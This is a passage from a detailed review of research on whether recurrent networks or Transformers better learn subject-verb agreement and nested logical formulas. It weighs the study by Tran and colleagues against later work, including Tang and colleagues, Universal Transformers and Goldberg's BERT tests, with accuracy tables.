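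Ravfogel and colleagues therefore added a second task, in which the answer can always be recovered in principle. They removed the case suffixes from the nouns, left the verbs intact and trained the network to restore the suffixes. Its F1 scores, which combine the share of predictions that were correct with the share of suffixes found, ranged from 65.0 to 85.5 out of 100 for individual suffixes. The network did better when a noun belonged to the nearest verb than when it belonged to another one, scoring 84.1 versus 76.9 for "-ak" in sentences with the verb "da" ("is"). This suggests a linear shortcut, "connect each noun to the closest verb". Ravfogel and colleagues call the evidence tentative because the two groups of sentences also differed in the distance between noun and verb.

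### What was settled by late 2018

Linzen and colleagues claimed that language modelling is an insufficient signal for learning agreement. Two groups independently refuted this on the original test sentences, at least for that kind of English text. Every study that counted attractors confirmed Linzen and colleagues' other main finding, that errors increase with the number of attractors.

It was less clear what the successful LSTMs had learned. In the slides for their conference talk, Kuncoro and colleagues reported that in around 80% of the Wikipedia sentences with several attractors, the head of the subject is also the first noun. A network could therefore do well on these sentences by remembering the first noun. When they tested their LSTM in a control condition without this correlation, they found that the first noun had confounded its results.

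"Agree with the first noun" cannot be the whole explanation either. This rule would give the right answer in every template sentence where a prepositional phrase or relative clause separates the subject from the verb, but the LSTM of Marvin and Linzen was close to chance on those. In sentences like "The bankers knew the officer smiles", the rule would be right only when the two nouns have the same number, but the LSTM scored 99%. No single rule, linear or hierarchical, fits both the corpus results and the template results. An LSTM may combine several cues, whose reliability depends on the words and on how often similar sentences occur in its training text.

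The Basque network was trained directly on grammatical number, so its results do not show how much an LSTM would learn from Basque text alone.

Two LSTMs with 50 units each, trained on the same text, had error rates of 32.6% and 8.0% on sentences with one attractor. If training choices alone can produce a difference that large, a gap between an LSTM and a Transformer is weak evidence about their designs unless the researchers tuned both with equal care.

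## Why did recurrence appear to beat attention in 2018?

Tran and colleagues trained an LSTM and a Transformer on Linzen and colleagues' Wikipedia sentences, and the LSTM chose the right verb form more often. It also did better on a second task, identifying the logical relation between two nested formulas. Tran and colleagues concluded that recurrence is important for modelling hierarchy. Their results are also consistent with a simpler explanation, that the Transformer was not trained as well as the LSTM.

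The comparison mattered in practice because Transformers could be trained faster than recurrent networks and had achieved the best results in machine translation. A Transformer processes all the words of a training text in parallel, which suits modern hardware much better than processing them one after another, as a recurrent network must. But studies of hierarchical structure had concentrated on recurrent networks, so it was unclear whether Transformers were worse at learning structure. Tran and colleagues chose the Transformer over a convolutional network, the other main non-recurrent design, because a Transformer always has access to the whole preceding text.

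### The agreement experiment

Tran and colleagues used 10% of the corpus (about 135,000 sentences) for training and 1% to check progress, and tested the networks on the rest. They treated rare words as the 2016 study did, and trained each design both to predict number and as a language model.

To choose the settings, they ran a grid search, which means trying every combination of the values below and keeping the best.

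| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Layers | 2, 3, 4 |
| Size of word vectors and hidden layers | 128, 256, 512 |
| Dropout (share of units switched off at random during training) | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 |
| Learning rate | 0.00001, 0.0001, 0.001 |
| Attention heads (Transformer only) | 2, 4 |

If word vectors and hidden layers always had the same size, this makes 81 combinations for the LSTM and 162 for the Transformer.

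Tran and colleagues plotted their results as curves, on a scale from 60% to 100% accuracy, but did not publish the underlying numbers, so the differences between models can only be estimated. Both language models were highly accurate overall. The LSTM was slightly ahead on easy sentences, and its lead grew as the distance between subject and verb increased (up to 16 words) and as the number of attractors rose from one to four. In slides for a November 2018 talk, Rachael Tatman of Kaggle, a data-science platform, noted that the two number-prediction models had similar accuracy across distances, but that the LSTM language model was much better over long distances and the LSTM had a strong lead on sentences with attractors.

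*Universal Transformers* reports exact figures for another plain Transformer on the same corpus, and they show a different pattern. The Transformer's overall accuracy was 96.2%, compared with 99.1% for the best previously published LSTM. The LSTM led by 3.1 percentage points on sentences with one attractor, but the two were level at four (about 90%), and the Transformer led by 4.1 points at five. Different groups trained the two networks, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that a Transformer's disadvantage does not always grow with the number of attractors.

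Tran and colleagues were surprised that their language models outperformed their number-prediction networks, the reverse of what Linzen and colleagues had found. They suggested two reasons, better optimisation and the use of the same word vectors for input and output, but did not investigate either. Another possible reason is that a language model learns from every word of a training sentence, while a number-prediction network gets only one label per sentence. The language models could also use the meaning of the verb, which the number-prediction networks are not given.

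### Which words the Transformer attended to

Tran and colleagues also examined the attention weights of the Transformer trained on number prediction. For each attention head, they counted how often the subject received more weight than any other word before the verb. The network had four layers with two heads each. One head in the third layer and one in the top layer frequently gave the subject the most weight, but how often they did so declined roughly linearly with distance.

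This is only weak evidence that the Transformer is worse at locating distant subjects. The analysis covered only sentences that the network got right, so it does not show whether these heads missed the subject more often when the network made an error. Some decline is also likely because a more distant subject usually competes with more words for attention.

The upper layers are also difficult to interpret because, by the third layer, the vector at each position combines information from several words. In "The keys to the cabinet", the vector at "cabinet" could contain the number of "keys", so a head that attends to "cabinet" might still retrieve the right number. Tran and colleagues caution that the exact role of the different heads is hard to interpret.

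### Logical inference with nested formulas

The second task uses an artificial language that Bowman and colleagues introduced in 2015. It has six words (a to f) and three operators ("and", "or" and "not"). The network receives two formulas and has to identify which of seven relations holds between them, such as equivalence, entailment, contradiction or independence. For example, "f and a" entails "d or f", because f is true whenever "f and a" is true, and "d or f" is true whenever f is true.

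The grouping of symbols affects whether a formula is true. "Not (a or b)" and "(not a) or b" contain the same symbols in the same order, but if a is false and b is true, only the second is true. To check that the task requires more than recognising symbols, Tran and colleagues trained three models that ignored symbol order. The best was less than 59% accurate. Models of this kind reached 77% on a well-known inference task with English sentences, so the artificial task offers fewer shortcuts.

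Tran and colleagues generated 60,000 pairs of formulas with 1 to 12 operators and used 80% for training, 10% for development and 10% for testing. Each network converted the two formulas separately into vectors of fixed size, and a small classifier then predicted the relation from the two vectors. The LSTM used its final hidden state as the vector for a formula. The Transformer produced one vector for each of the n symbols, h₁ to hₙ, so it needed an additional step to combine them. With H as the matrix of these vectors and d as their size, it computed two weighted averages,

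zᵢ = softmax(qᵢH / √d) Hᵀ, for i = 1, 2,

where q₁ and q₂ are vectors learned in training that determine the weights. It then joined z₁ and z₂ into a single vector.

The two networks were about equally accurate when trained on formulas with up to 12 operators. When the training data included only formulas with up to 6, the LSTM was more accurate, both on new formulas of those lengths and on formulas with 7 to 12 operators.

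The Transformer could therefore learn the task, at least with the full training set. Restricting the formulas to 6 operators also left less training data, which may explain why the Transformer fell behind even on familiar lengths. Longer formulas added positions that were absent from training. Both problems can also arise in tasks that don't involve hierarchy.

Later studies repeated the test, training models on at most 6 operators. *Ordered Memory* (2019) reports that its Transformer failed to train and learned only how common each relation was. It suggests that the problem could be intrinsic to self-attention and cites similar results by Tran and colleagues, although their Transformer had matched the LSTM when trained on all lengths. *Investigating Recurrent Transformers with Dynamic Halt* (2024) got far better results from a plain Transformer with a newer positional encoding. *Sparse Universal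 Transformer* (2023) tested a Transformer that applies the same layer repeatedly. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Operators in the test formulas | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (2019) | 88 | 84 | 80 | 78 | 71 | 69 |
| Plain Transformer (2019) | 51 | 52 | 51 | 51 | 51 | 48 |
| Plain Transformer (2024) | 91 | 81 | 73 | 65 | 58 | 54 |
| Universal Transformer (2024) | 77 | 65 | 57 | 51 | 50 | 47 |
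| Sparse Universal Transformer (2023) | 98 | 97 | 94 | 90 | 88 | 81 |

The 2024 Transformer was slightly better than the LSTM on formulas with 7 operators but 15 points worse on those with 12. So plain Transformers do have the weakness on long formulas that Tran and colleagues found, though much of the earlier failure came from how researchers had built and trained the models. *On the Design Space Between Transformers and Recursive Neural Nets* (2024) still lists logical inference among the tasks on which Transformers struggle to generalise.

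*Sparse Universal Transformer* presents its result as confirmation of Tran and colleagues' findings, because reusing a layer is a form of recurrence. But this recurrence runs from layer to layer and processes all the symbols in parallel at each step, whereas an LSTM's runs from one symbol to the next. A network that reuses layers does not have to compress what it has read into one state, so its success is weak evidence about the effect of compression. Reusing layers is also not enough by itself to improve accuracy, since the Universal Transformer, which also reuses layers, had lower accuracy than the plain Transformer in the 2024 study.

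LSTMs can also have an advantage on longer sequences when there is no nesting. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) tested how well networks track a state through a series of operations. After training on sequences of up to 20 steps, an LSTM made no errors on longer ones. The accuracy of a Transformer that wrote out its intermediate steps fell from 99% to zero as sequences got longer. Generalising to longer sequences and representing hierarchy are therefore separate abilities, and the logical-inference test combines them.

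### From the scores to the conclusion

The argument of Tran and colleagues has four steps:

1. Agreement and logical inference both require a network to use hierarchical structure.
2. The LSTM scored higher on both, even though a Transformer has a shorter path between distant words.
3. The LSTM has to compress everything it has read into one vector before each prediction, which forces it to learn the structure of its input better.
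4. Recurrence therefore "should not be sacrificed for efficiency when hierarchical structure matters for the task".

In "The Importance of Being Recurrent for Modeling Hierarchical Structure" (2018), Tran, Bisazza and Monz reported that LSTMs "slightly but consistently" outperformed Transformers, but cautioned that this "does not imply that LSTMs should always be preferred". They acknowledged that Transformers and convolutional networks had matched or outperformed LSTMs in machine translation, and described their study as a first answer.

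The claim that agreement requires hierarchy is doubtful for this corpus, because a model can choose the right verb form in most of its sentences with several attractors just by remembering the first noun. Tran and colleagues did not report separate results for sentences where the first noun is not the head of the subject, so the LSTM's lead could partly reflect a better memory for the start of the sentence.

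Even if agreement were a perfect test of hierarchy, the comparison would not isolate the effect of recurrence. An LSTM also has gates, which had clearly helped in the 2016 study. A Transformer has to learn to use position encodings, whereas a recurrent network receives the words in order. Either of these differences could affect the scores.

### Was the comparison fair?

Tran and colleagues do not say how many times they trained each network, and they report no variation between runs. Chance differences between test sentences are a minor concern, since roughly 3,000 of the sentences have three or more attractors. Differences between training runs are harder to rule out, even when one network leads consistently over many distances, because all the points on a curve come from the same trained network. In the 2024 study of logical inference, the standard deviation across three runs of the plain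 Transformer was as high as 4.5 points. Linzen and colleagues had averaged their main results over repeated runs, and *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), another study of agreement, examined ten versions of one Transformer trained from different random seeds.

The grid search tried twice as many combinations of settings for the Transformer as for the LSTM, but its range may have suited the LSTM better. The original Transformer for translation had six layers, eight heads and a dropout rate of 0.1, all outside that range. The Transformer in the attention analysis had four layers, the maximum that Tran and colleagues allowed, so a deeper one might have done better. The original Transformer also used a warm-up, a gradual increase in the learning rate at the start of training, which Tran and colleagues do not mention. However, the best settings for translation are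 not necessarily the best for a much smaller set of single sentences.

Tatman asked whether the paper had left out common tricks for training Transformers, and suggested that LSTMs might have done better because researchers had had more time to learn how to train them. In *Why Self-Attention?*, Tang, Müller and colleagues (2018) likewise attributed the Transformer's poor performance to the choice of settings, based on their own translation experiments.

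The LSTM language model was also slightly better than the Transformer at predicting text in general. Tran and colleagues report validation perplexities of 67.06 for the LSTM and 69.14 for the Transformer, so the LSTM gave the actual next word about 3% more probability on average (69.14 / 67.06 ≈ 1.03).

Tang and colleagues describe the opposite result, with the recurrent network having the higher perplexity. The discrepancy seems to come from a revision that Tran and colleagues made in August 2018 to the paper they had first posted in March. The description by Tang and colleagues fits the March version, but the LSTM has the lower perplexity in both the August version and the published paper.

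With the published figures, part of the LSTM's lead on agreement may come from being a better language model overall. If it had been worse at predicting text, that lead would have seemed specific to grammar. However, perplexity is not a reliable guide to agreement across designs, and a difference of 3% is too small to settle the matter. The perplexity difference also doesn't directly apply to the number-prediction networks, which do not predict text.

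### Does compression force a network to learn structure?

Tran and colleagues compare their explanation with the hypothesis that limits on human memory helped give language its hierarchical structure. Even if those limits did shape language, a limited memory would not necessarily make a learner better at discovering the structure of a language that already exists.

The experiments did not test the compression explanation directly, because Tran and colleagues did not report how the degree of compression affected the results. If compression alone were responsible for the recurrent networks' advantage, a smaller hidden state should probably help. Kuncoro and colleagues found that smaller hidden states did worse, especially on sentences with several attractors. Compression might become useful only once a network has a certain capacity, but the explanation would then need to include how much capacity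 is required.

Another test is to give an LSTM attention over what it has already read, so that it no longer depends on a single vector. *Universal Transformers* quotes results for such a network from earlier work. On sentences with four attractors, it was right in 90.7% of cases, compared with 90.0% for the best plain LSTM, and it was also slightly ahead with one, two and three. Removing the single-vector bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on these sentences, where compression should have helped most.

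In the logical-inference experiment, the Transformer also had to reduce each formula to a fixed-size vector before the classifier could compare the two, yet it generalised less well than the LSTM. Compressing the input only at the end is therefore not enough to match the LSTM. If compression explains the LSTM's advantage, it must be compression at every step, which is hard to separate from other effects of reading in order.

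Models also do not need compression to prefer hierarchical rules. *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (2025) found that Transformers without recurrence preferred the hierarchical rule when forming German questions and passive sentences, but a linear rule when changing the tense of verbs.

The best evidence for compression is the success of Kuncoro and colleagues' recurrent neural network grammars, which compress each finished phrase into one vector. But those networks learned which words belong together from syntax trees. A plain LSTM has to compress its input without that information, and nothing in its design makes it treat a phrase as a unit.

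## Was the cause recurrence or the experimental settings?

If recurrence itself gave the LSTM its lead in Tran and colleagues' experiments, the lead should persist when the settings, the amount of training text or the task change. Two other studies from 2018 let us check this. Tang and colleagues compared recurrent networks with Transformers in translation, and the Transformer did slightly better unless training data was scarce. *Universal Transformers* tested a plain Transformer on the original Wikipedia sentences and reported separate scores for each number of attractors.

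### Agreement in translation

In a translation system, an encoder reads the source sentence and a decoder writes the translation word by word. The decoder assigns a probability to every word it could write next, so researchers can use it to score existing translations. *How Grammatical is Character-level Neural Machine Translation?* (Sennrich, 2016) introduced LingEval97 for this kind of scoring. It is a set of 97,000 contrastive pairs for translation from English into German. Each pair consists of a reference translation and a copy to which a program has added one error.

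In the agreement pairs, the error is a verb with the wrong number. For an English sentence containing "plan will be approved", the reference has "Plan verabschiedet wird" and the altered copy has "Plan verabschiedet werden", with a plural auxiliary. If S is the English sentence, the model passes when

P(reference | S) > P(altered copy | S).

Tang and colleagues used the 35,105 agreement pairs and reported average accuracy for pairs with the subject and verb more than ten words apart. They trained a recurrent network (an LSTM), a convolutional network and a Transformer with the same software, on 5.9 million sentence pairs. They also trained a "bi-deep" recurrent network, then the state of the art among recurrent translation models, with different software. The table includes BLEU, a standard measure of how closely a system's translations match a human reference.

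| Model | Accuracy beyond ten words | BLEU (2017 news test) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 95.1% | 25.1 | 6.1 |
| Recurrent, bi-deep | 96.3% | 26.1 | 5.7 |
| Convolutional | 84.9% | 25.2 | 7.0 |
| Transformer | 97.1% | 27.5 | 4.5 |

The Transformer had the highest average accuracy, but its lead did not grow with distance. It beat the bi-deep network at distances of 11 and 12 words, but from 13 words on it did no better or slightly worse. Tang and colleagues found no evidence that Transformers are better than recurrent networks at long-distance agreement.

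The convolutional network is a clearer counterexample to the idea that short paths make distant words easier to connect. With windows of k words, it connects two words n positions apart in n/(k − 1) steps, rounded up. For words 12 positions apart and windows of three words, that is 6 steps, compared with 12 in a recurrent network. But the convolutional network did much worse than the recurrent one.

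The convolutional network was less accurate partly because its context was limited. With eight layers and windows of three words, it could use at most 16 words of context. Widening the windows to seven words raised its accuracy to 91.3%, although its BLEU score fell slightly, from 25.2 to 24.6. But it also did worse than the recurrent network at distances well within its range, so limited context was not the only problem.

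### How much do small differences mean?

Besides using self-attention, a Transformer differs from a recurrent translation model in other components, such as its several layers of attention to the source sentence and its additional feed-forward layers. After publication, Tang and colleagues therefore trained new versions of all three designs that shared as many of these components as possible. The recurrent network now scored 96.9% on long-distance agreement, the Transformer 96.6% and the convolutional network 85.0%.

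The 0.3-point gap between the recurrent network and the Transformer is too small to interpret. Vamvas and Sennrich (2021), in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, trained three large translation Transformers that differed only in their random starting points. Their scores on human-written agreement pairs of the same kind averaged 97.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points.

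The shared components made a larger difference on Tang and colleagues' other task, translating ambiguous words such as the German "Schlange", which can mean "snake" or "line". In translation from German into English, the original Transformer chose the right meaning in 90.3% of cases and the recurrent network in 84.0%. With shared components, the gap shrank from 6.3 points to 1.0. Most of the apparent advantage of self-attention over recurrence thus came from components that a recurrent network can also use.

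Vamvas and Sennrich also give a reason to be careful with a two-point gap, like the one between the Transformer and the first recurrent network. They tested their models for mistakes that translation systems hardly ever make, such as using the genitive case after German prepositions that require the dative. Their large Transformers still preferred the wrong version in 4.6% of the pairs. When the researchers built the pairs from machine translations instead of human ones, the rate fell to 0.1%. The human translations contained wording that the models were unlikely to produce, which made the models' preferences less reliable.

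On agreement, the same Transformers also scored higher when the test used machine translations (99.2%) instead of human translations (97.1%). Vamvas and Sennrich acknowledge that machine translations probably contain fewer ambiguous cases, which may explain some of the improvement. Even so, some errors in contrastive tests probably come from unfamiliar wording rather than a failure to track the subject.

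### Recreating the LSTM's lead

Tang and colleagues then tried to find out why Tran and colleagues had obtained a different result. They first reduced the training data to about 135,000 sentence pairs, roughly as many sentences as Tran and colleagues had used. They then also adopted similar settings: four layers instead of eight, word vectors of 128 numbers instead of 512, more dropout and a higher initial learning rate. With these settings, they trained Transformers with two, four and eight attention heads.

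| Training pairs | Settings | Heads | Recurrent | Transformer | Recurrent network's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 million | Original | 8 | 95.1% | 97.1% | −2.0 |
| 135,000 | Original | 8 | 77.3% | 74.6% | 2.7 |
| 135,000 | Like Tran and colleagues | 2 | 77.7% | 71.9% | 5.8 |
| 135,000 | Like Tran and colleagues | 4 | 77.7% | 73.8% | 3.9 |
| 135,000 | Like Tran and colleagues | 8 | 77.7% | 75.3% | 2.4 |

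In the standard design, heads split a layer's width between them, so adding heads does not make the layer wider. With vectors of 128 numbers, two heads work with 64 numbers each, and eight work with 16 each. The gain comes from having more separate weightings of the words. Tang and colleagues suggest that with many heads, some can attend to distant words while others attend to nearby ones, but with only one or a few, nearby words may crowd out distant ones. They did not test this explanation directly.

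Tang and colleagues' figures only partly support their view that the choice of settings explains the result of Tran and colleagues. Increasing the number of heads from two to eight cut the recurrent network's lead from 5.8 points to 2.4. With the original settings and eight heads, it led by 2.7 points, although Tang and colleagues described the two networks' performance as similar.

The amount of training data seems to have mattered at least as much. With the original settings and eight heads, the recurrent network led by 2.7 points when both networks learned from 135,000 pairs, and the Transformer led by 2.0 when they learned from 5.9 million. This swing of 4.7 points is larger than the effect of the number of heads. Tang and colleagues considered and rejected this explanation because the Transformer trained on less data did not fall behind as they had expected. They do not report how much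 results varied between runs, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain, but the results fit the hypothesis that a Transformer needs more data than a recurrent network to learn agreement equally well. If so, the LSTM's lead was real under the conditions that Tran and colleagues chose but would not hold in general.

The experiment also shows how a careful search for good settings can miss an important one. Tran and colleagues tried two and four heads. In the translation experiment, the number of heads hardly affected perplexity, which was 36.9 with two heads, 35.8 with four and 36.0 with eight. Choosing the network with the lowest perplexity would have meant using four heads, although eight gave better agreement. All three Transformers also had lower perplexity than the recurrent network (39.2), yet made more agreement errors.

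### How far does translation carry over?

Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their study is not a replication, since the task and the test set differ. Several of these differences affect what the results can show about Tran and colleagues' claim.

If the English sentence contains "is" or "are", a translation model may be able to take the grammatical number from that verb without finding the German subject. A language model that reads "The keys to the cabinet" has no source sentence to use. But using the source sentence takes some skill at translation, and the networks trained on 135,000 pairs had little. Their BLEU scores on the 2017 news test were between 7.8 and 11.9, compared with 25 or more for the networks trained on all the data, so some of their agreement errors may come from poor translation in general.

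The recurrent network in these experiments also used attention. At each step, its decoder could attend to the encoder's states for all the source words, so the network did not have to compress the English sentence into one vector. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether compression forces an LSTM to learn structure.

Finally, the test measures the effect of distance but not of attractors. Tang and colleagues did not count the nouns between subject and verb, or distinguish attractors from nouns that match the subject in number. Attractors had been the main difficulty for Linzen and colleagues' LSTM, while distance alone had made little difference.

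In the main comparison, the Transformer beat both recurrent networks. A recurrent network did better among the networks trained on little data and, by 0.3 points, among the versions with shared components. Later work has sometimes simplified this outcome. For example, Ye and Toral (2020) write in *Fine-grained Human Evaluation of Transformer and Recurrent Approaches to Neural Machine Translation* that the recurrent system outperformed the Transformer on the agreement task.

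Ye and Toral also describe a 2019 study by Yang and colleagues in which the ranking of recurrent networks and Transformers depended on the training task. A recurrent network was better than a Transformer at detecting words that had been moved out of order when both were trained on that task, but the Transformer learned more about word order when both were trained to translate. Comparisons of translation models may therefore not predict how language models compare.

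### The same corpus, the opposite pattern

*Universal Transformers* avoids these problems because it tested language models on the original English corpus. It compared a plain Transformer and the Universal Transformer with the best results from *Memory Architectures in Recurrent Neural Network Language Models* (Yogatama, Miao and colleagues, 2018). These cover three recurrent designs: a plain LSTM, one with attention over what it has already read, and one with a stack as extra memory. The table gives accuracy in per cent by number of attractors. The test sentence counts come from the conference slides of Kuncoro and colleagues.

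| Attractors | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test sentences | 1,146,330 | 52,599 | 9,380 | 2,051 | 561 | 159 | 1,211,080 |
| LSTM | 99.3 | 97.2 | 95.0 | 92.2 | 90.0 | 84.2 | 99.1 |
| With attention | 99.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 92.9 | 90.7 | 84.2 | 99.2 |
| With a stack | 99.4 | 97.9 | 96.5 | 93.5 | 91.6 | 88.0 | 99.2 |
| Plain Transformer | 97.3 | 94.1 | 93.2 | 91.7 | 90.1 | 88.3 | 96.2 |
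| Universal Transformer | 99.3 | 97.1 | 96.9 | 94.0 | 92.1 | 89.2 | 99.2 |
| The same with dynamic halting | 99.4 | 96.9 | 96.7 | 94.4 | 93.2 | 90.7 | 99.2 |

Sentences without attractors make up 94.7% of the data and almost entirely determine the total scores, while those with four or five attractors make up only 0.06%. The plain Transformer has the lowest total by about three points, which seems to confirm the result of Tran and colleagues only if the models are judged by totals alone.

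The LSTM's lead over the plain Transformer shrinks from 3.1 points with one attractor to 1.8 with two and 0.5 with three, and disappears with four. Tran and colleagues had found that the lead grew as attractors were added.

The Transformer's 4.1-point lead with five attractors is much less certain, because it amounts to about seven of the 159 sentences and could easily be chance. The narrowing of the gap between the models from one attractor to three is better evidence, because it is based on thousands of sentences.

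The plain Transformer's main weakness was on sentences without attractors, where its error rate was 2.7%, compared with 0.7% for the LSTM. That difference amounts to about 23,000 more errors, almost twice the number of test sentences with two or more attractors. In sentences without attractors, making the verb agree with the nearest noun usually works, so an inability to represent hierarchy is unlikely to be the cause of these errors. Inadequate training, or trouble recognising which words are plural, would explain them better.

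The Transformer's published total of 96.2% also doesn't match its six separate scores, which average 97.1% when weighted by the numbers of sentences above. Either one of the published figures is wrong or the total covers a different set of sentences. The other models' totals are within about 0.1 points of their weighted averages.

The comparison also depends on which LSTM is used. On sentences with four attractors, the best plain LSTM from Kuncoro and colleagues was right 86.2% of the time, while the one from Yogatama and colleagues was right 90.0% of the time. The plain Transformer, at 90.1%, is almost four points ahead of the first but about level with the second.

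Of the three recurrent networks, the one with a stack did best on sentences with attractors. Recurrence cannot explain its advantage, because the other two are also recurrent. *Finding Syntactic Representations in Neural Stacks* (2019) compared an LSTM with three stack networks trained directly on number, and again overall accuracy hid a difference. All four scored 98.88% or 98.89% overall, but on sentences with at least two attractors, two of the stack networks scored about 91.8% and the LSTM 90.2%. Transformers can also have stacks. In *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, Transformers with one type of stack generalised better on several tests of hierarchy than recurrent networks with stacks.

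### Recurrence over depth

The Universal Transformer's higher scores might still seem to support recurrence, because its designers describe it as a recurrent model. But what it repeats is a layer, not an update for each word. If xᵢ is word i of the sentence, hᵢ the LSTM's state after reading it, and Hᵗ the set of vectors for all the words after layer or step t, the designs differ as follows:

- LSTM: hᵢ = G(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ)
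- Plain Transformer: Hᵗ = Fₜ(Hᵗ⁻¹)
- Universal Transformer: Hᵗ = F(Hᵗ⁻¹)

The LSTM applies the same function G to every word. The Universal Transformer applies the same function F at every step, whereas a plain Transformer has a different function Fₜ in each layer. The Universal Transformer is therefore recurrent over depth, not over positions in the sentence.

For "The keys to the cabinet", an LSTM makes five updates, one per word, and ends with a single state. The Universal Transformer starts with five vectors and revises all five in every step, using self-attention to exchange information between them. The number of steps need not depend on the number of words. In the version with dynamic halting, the network learns when to stop revising each word's vector, so it can revise some more times than others.

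"Universal Transformers" attributes its model's gains to an inductive bias towards iterative or recursive transformations. The agreement scores are consistent with that explanation but do not rule out others. Compared with the plain Transformer, accuracy rose by 2.0 points on sentences without attractors, 3.7 points on those with two and 0.9 points on those with five. If reusing one layer had mainly helped with hierarchy, accuracy should have risen most on the hardest sentences, those with five attractors. The same pattern could come from better training, or from less overfitting because the network has fewer separate parameters.

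Dynamic halting helped more in the hardest cases, adding 1.1 points with four attractors (about six more sentences correct) and 1.5 points with five (about two more). These are too few sentences to support a conclusion.

The results count against Tran and colleagues' explanation for the LSTM's lead. The Universal Transformer, which does not compress the sentence into one state, scored within 0.1 points of the best plain LSTM on sentences with no attractors or one, and did better on sentences with two or more. A network can therefore reach an LSTM's accuracy on this corpus without passing a state from word to word.

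*Universal Transformers* also gives a theoretical reason why some form of recurrence could matter. A plain Transformer with T layers performs T sequential steps, whatever the input length. If a task requires one step per word, with each step depending on the one before, such a network must fail on some inputs longer than T words. An LSTM avoids this limit by performing one step per word, and a Universal Transformer can avoid it if the number of steps grows with the input length. Agreement across several levels of nested clauses might be such a task. But the Wikipedia sentences are seldom deeply nested, so even a perfect score on them would not show whether the limit matters for grammar.

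## How did large pretrained Transformers do on the same sentences?

In the 2018 comparisons, researchers trained small Transformers for each experiment. That same year, OpenAI and Google released much larger ones, GPT and BERT. These were pretrained, meaning they had already been trained on a billion words of text or more, and anyone could download and test them as they were. BERT did very well on the agreement tests when given the whole sentence except the verb. Given only the words before the verb, both models did much worse, and on some tests no better than LSTMs. By 2025, Transformers that read only from left to right were choosing the correct verb form in 96% to 99% of English test pairs.

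### Testing BERT with a hidden verb

Goldberg (2019), in *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, expected an attention-based model to fail. Goldberg had worked on the 2016 study and knew the results of Tran and colleagues. BERT also seemed likely to be worse at syntax than recurrent networks because it has no recurrent state and gets word order only from its position codes.

The test needed some changes, because BERT does not predict the next word. During its training, a program hid some of the words in each passage behind a mask symbol, and BERT learned to fill them in from the words on both sides. Goldberg therefore gave BERT the complete sentence with only the verb masked. For "the game that the guard hates ___ bad", BERT passes if

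P(is | the game that the guard hates ___ bad) > P(are | the game that the guard hates ___ bad).

On the Wikipedia sentences of Linzen and colleagues, the smaller BERT model, BERT-Base, was right in 97% of cases with one, two or four attractors and 96% with three. The larger BERT-Large had almost identical scores. Every earlier network had made more errors as attractors were added, but BERT's accuracy hardly changed.

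On the English nonce sentences of Gulordava and colleagues, BERT-Base scored 83% and BERT-Large 80%, compared with 74% for the LSTM. This is weaker evidence about attractors, because 311 of the 383 test items had none. The set also seems to have included some ordinary sentences, because Gulordava and colleagues made only 369 English nonce sentences.

The differences were largest on Marvin and Linzen's template sentences. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The LSTM and human figures come from the 2018 study.

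| Construction | BERT-Base | BERT-Large | LSTM | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 100 | 100 | 94 | 96 |
| Second clause | 83 | 86 | 99 | 93 |
| Nearby second verb ("The authors laugh and swim") | 89 | 86 | 90 | 82 |
| Distant second verb | 98 | 97 | 61 | 82 |
| Across a prepositional phrase | 85 | 85 | 57 | 85 |
| Across a subject relative clause | 84 | 85 | 56 | 88 |
| Across an object relative clause | 89 | 85 | 50 | 85 |
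| The same without "that" | 86 | 81 | 52 | 82 |
| Inside an object relative clause | 95 | 99 | 84 | 78 |
| The same without "that" | 79 | 82 | 71 | 79 |

BERT-Base matched or beat people on eight of the ten constructions. It did worse than the LSTM on two: the second clause ("The bankers knew the officer smiles") and the nearby second verb, where it trailed by one point. Goldberg suspected that the LSTM scored high on these two because it had overfit to particular constructions, not because it had learned syntax well, but did not test this. In the second clause, the verb directly follows its subject, so a model can score 100% by making the verb agree with the nearest noun.

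### Which way could the differences push the scores?

Goldberg warned that these scores are not strictly comparable with earlier ones. The differences between the tests do not all favour BERT.

The words after the verb probably helped BERT a lot. In a sentence such as "The keys to the cabinet ___ on the table and open every door", the second verb shows that the subject is plural. The position of the gap gives BERT a less obvious advantage, as van Schijndel, Mueller and Linzen (2019) point out in *Quantity doesn't buy quality syntax with neural language models*. If the masked word in "The farmer that the parents love ___" ends the sentence, it must be the main verb, because no later word could be. BERT then doesn't have to work out where the relative clause ends, which is the hard part for a left-to-right model.

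BERT also had an advantage in its training text. It was trained on 3.3 billion words, roughly 40 times as many as the LSTM of Gulordava and colleagues. Some of that text came from Wikipedia, the source of the 2016 test sentences, so BERT, unlike that LSTM, may have seen some of them in training. Goldberg argued that BERT's success on the nonce and template sentences rules out memorisation. This is a convincing argument that BERT had not simply memorised the sentences, but its scores on the nonce and template sentences could still depend heavily on the amount of training text.

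Goldberg left out every case of "is" or "are" from the Wikipedia and nonce sets, because a noun after the verb can reveal the answer, as in "The winners ___ teachers". Leaving these cases out generally lowered BERT's scores slightly. It also removed a large part of the test, leaving 24,031 sentences with one attractor, compared with 52,599 in the 2016 test set.

BERT could only fill the gap with a single item from its vocabulary, so Goldberg also left out verbs if either form was missing from it. This removed 680 Wikipedia sentences, with verbs such as "inhabit" and "contradicts", and about 15% of the template pairs, which used "swims" or "admires". These verbs are uncommon, and Marvin and Linzen's LSTM had done badly on "swims" even in simple sentences. Without them, the LSTM's 94% on simple sentences would probably have been a few points higher, so the omission exaggerates BERT's lead.

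Model size made surprisingly little difference. On the template sentences, BERT-Large did better than BERT-Base on four constructions, worse on four and the same on two. On the nonce sentences, it scored three points lower. Later studies of grammar more broadly have usually found that larger models do better, so this result may be peculiar to these two networks.

### Taking away the rest of the sentence

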